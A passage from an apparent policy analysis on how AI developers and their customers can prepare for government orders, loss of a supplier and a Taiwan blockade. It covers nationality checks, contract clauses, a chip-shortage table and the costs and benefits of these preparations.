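**Checks on users' nationality** would have helped with the June 2026 order, when Anthropic could not separate foreign persons from other users. A developer could ask its business customers to certify in advance which of their users are not foreign persons, and to keep those users on separate accounts. It would need this only for its most capable models, the most likely targets of another order. Developers should also record which organisation controls each account, because Commerce restored access to Mythos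 5 by organisation, not nationality.

Customers can lie in such checks, and Zhou notes that Anthropic told investors third parties had circumvented its existing controls. Consumers are also much harder to check than companies. But a developer that could certify even half of its business users could offer officials an alternative to a complete shutdown.

When a government customer leaves, it risks losing a tool its staff depend on, and the developer risks being accused of sabotage. Amodei promised in March to keep providing models to the military during any transition, according to daily.dev's summary of his statement. A contract could have settled this earlier by fixing the length of the handover, the price, the support the developer must provide and whether the customer gets new versions in the meantime. It should also state that the usage policy stays in force until the handover ends, or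 the two sides will repeat their original dispute under a deadline.

A second model supplier protects a customer if the first becomes unavailable. The Department of War announced in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", according to Fortune. The move took more than three months, even though the department had a great deal of money and strongly wanted to leave. To switch in a day, a company has to connect the second model and test its own tasks on it beforehand.

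The second supplier also has to be one that can keep operating when the first cannot. A French hospital that buys from two American developers is protected if one goes bankrupt, but the US government could restrict both at once. An open-weight model running on the hospital's own machines would avoid that problem.

**Contract terms for military disruption** determine who pays when an attack or blockade stops the service. A useful clause names armed attack, blockade and the failure of a cloud provider, and applies even if no one has declared war. It also specifies whether the customer can stop paying, when it can end the contract, and what the supplier must do to restore the service elsewhere. A developer should compare this clause with the one in its cloud contract, because a gap between them leaves it in the position Cerebras described.

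Contracts need separate terms for orders from the developer's home state. The developer cannot promise to disobey such an order, but it can promise to suspend service only for the users and products the order covers, apply for a licence, refund prepaid fees and return the customer's data. Developers will resist paying for customers' lost profits, because they do not control the government. Customers can answer that only the developer can negotiate with officials about its model. A refund without compensation for lost profits seems a reasonable compromise, and the customers Anthropic expects to demand extra protection may well accept it.

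### A blockade of Taiwan, from the first day to the sixth month

Suppose China stops commercial ships and aircraft from reaching or leaving Taiwan for six months, without fighting the United States. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, and Boston Consulting Group estimate that Taiwan had 92 per cent of the capacity for making the most advanced logic chips (those with features below 10 nanometres) in 2019, and 69 per cent in 2022. AI models run on chips of this kind. Taiwan's share for AI chips is probably higher than 69 per cent, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them.

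**In the first days, AI services continue as normal.** Chips already in data centres keep working without Taiwan. Finished chips that would have left by air stay in warehouses, and insurers start to cancel war cover, as they did in the Gulf within three days. China might call its action a customs inspection, which could lead to a long dispute over whether a contract that excuses delays caused by "war" applies. A clause that names blockades or government action would be much safer. A developer should use these days to count the chips that have already left Taiwan and send the notices its contracts require.

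**Taiwan's chip production would begin to fail in the first weeks of a blockade.** Taiwan imports nearly all its energy. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in a 2025 study of blockades that Taiwan's natural gas would last about ten days and its coal about seven weeks. A wafer, the silicon disc from which chips are cut, takes about three months or more to process in an advanced factory, and a power failure during that time can ruin it. So even if China lifted the blockade after a month, customers could face a gap in deliveries long afterwards.

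Factories elsewhere could replace only part of this. TSMC produced its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona in October 2025, but such wafers still had to go to Taiwan then for advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Memory was already a problem without a blockade. *Anthropic遞交IPO上市申請 文件指晶片集中台灣具重大風險* (翁, 2026), a report by Taiwan's public broadcaster, says Anthropic's prospectus also mentions short supplies of high-bandwidth memory from South Korea and the United States.

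**Over the following months, the shortage begins to affect customers.** Suppose a developer has 500,000 chips when the blockade begins and expects 50,000 more each month. It uses 400,000 to serve customers and the rest for training. Contracts it has already signed will increase customer demand by 50,000 chips a month. Chips already outside Taiwan keep arriving for two months.

| Time since the start | Chips planned | Chips available | Chips that customers need | Left for training |
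|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 500,000 | 500,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 months | 600,000 | 600,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| 4 months | 700,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 | None |
| 6 months | 800,000 | 600,000 | 700,000 | None, with customers 100,000 short |

The developer can protect its customers for four months by giving up training. After six months it can meet only about 86 per cent of its commitments. It could try to rent more computing capacity, but every competitor would be bidding for the same machines. Short-term capacity was already expensive in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic spent $5 billion on it and went from a $974 million profit to a $567 million operating loss (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

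Each company in the chain would then look for an excuse in its own contract. The chip maker could point to the blockade, and the cloud provider to the missing chips. The developer would find it harder to defend itself against its customers if its contracts with them don't cover the risk. Anthropic, for example, has told investors that a blockade could disrupt chip supply for years. Such warnings help protect a company against claims by shareholders, but this one would make it hard for Anthropic to persuade a New York court that nobody could have guarded against a blockade.

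A supplier that can meet only some of its obligations also has to decide which customers go short. American sales law lets a seller in an unexpected shortage divide its goods among customers in any fair and reasonable way. That rule covers chips, but a court could apply it to online access only by analogy. A developer would do better to state in its contracts which customers it will serve first, for example hospitals before advertising agencies.

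The developer's own debts could also become harder to pay. Rijo put Anthropic's computing commitments at $895.4 billion in November, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its cash at $131 billion. The commitments run over years, and Anthropic would presumably not have to pay for machines that never arrived. But it planned to pay for its computing out of growing sales, and sales cannot grow for long without new chips. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated in 2022 that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. A recession might reduce the pressure, because customers in trouble might use less AI.

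Governments would also get priority over other customers. If the Defense Production Act were still in force, the Pentagon could use a rated order to take 60,000 of the developer's chips in the fourth month. Other customers would be 10 per cent short at once, two months before any shortage in the table, and 23 per cent short by the sixth month. The Act would protect the developer from those customers' claims for damages. An order to a factory in Taiwan would not get more chips through a blockade, so American law could only redistribute those that had already arrived.

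### Whether the plans are worth their cost

One objection to preparing is that it costs money every year, while most companies will never face a missile strike or an is-informed letter. Plans can also fail, as they did in the UAE when a second AWS zone went down. MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says* reports that Anthropic feared billions of dollars in losses from the government's measures. No contract clause could have prevented those losses, because much of the danger came from customers' fear of the government.

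The objection is weak when applied to copying data. Suppose the records lost by the logistics company in Dubai, which would cost $600,000 to rebuild, fill 10 terabytes. Standard cloud storage in Frankfurt has a list price of roughly 2.5 cents per gigabyte a month, so a second copy would cost about $3,000 a year plus the charge for moving it. The copy pays for itself if the chance of losing the original is above 0.5 per cent a year, or once in 200 years. Insurance may not be an alternative, since Yahoo Finance reported that Amazon's own policies did not cover its damage.

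The objection is much stronger against a complete duplicate. If the same company kept a second set of machines running all year, it would pay another $120,000. If an outage cost it $50,000 a day and the duplicate saved ten days, the company would break even only if the chance of such an outage were about 24 per cent every year. Few companies outside a war zone face a risk that high, so most should pay for the copy and accept a slower recovery. A hospital or a payment system might reasonably decide otherwise, because an outage there also harms people outside the organisation.

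Nobody has published an estimate of what nationality checks would cost a developer, but they could save a lot of revenue. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion is about $185 million a day. Another 18-day order that stopped products bringing in a tenth of that would put about $330 million at risk. Checks that preserved half of those sales would save about $165 million, and might also keep some customers from leaving for good. But the developer would lose any customers who refused to hand over personal details and signed up with a competitor instead. As with ownership checks, the effort is probably worthwhile only for large business accounts.

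Preparing for a conflict over Taiwan looks the most expensive, since 100,000 spare chips at $30,000 each would cost $3 billion and lose value every month. But a developer can use the spare chips to train models and avoid promising that capacity to customers. In a blockade, it would then give up research before breaking a contract.
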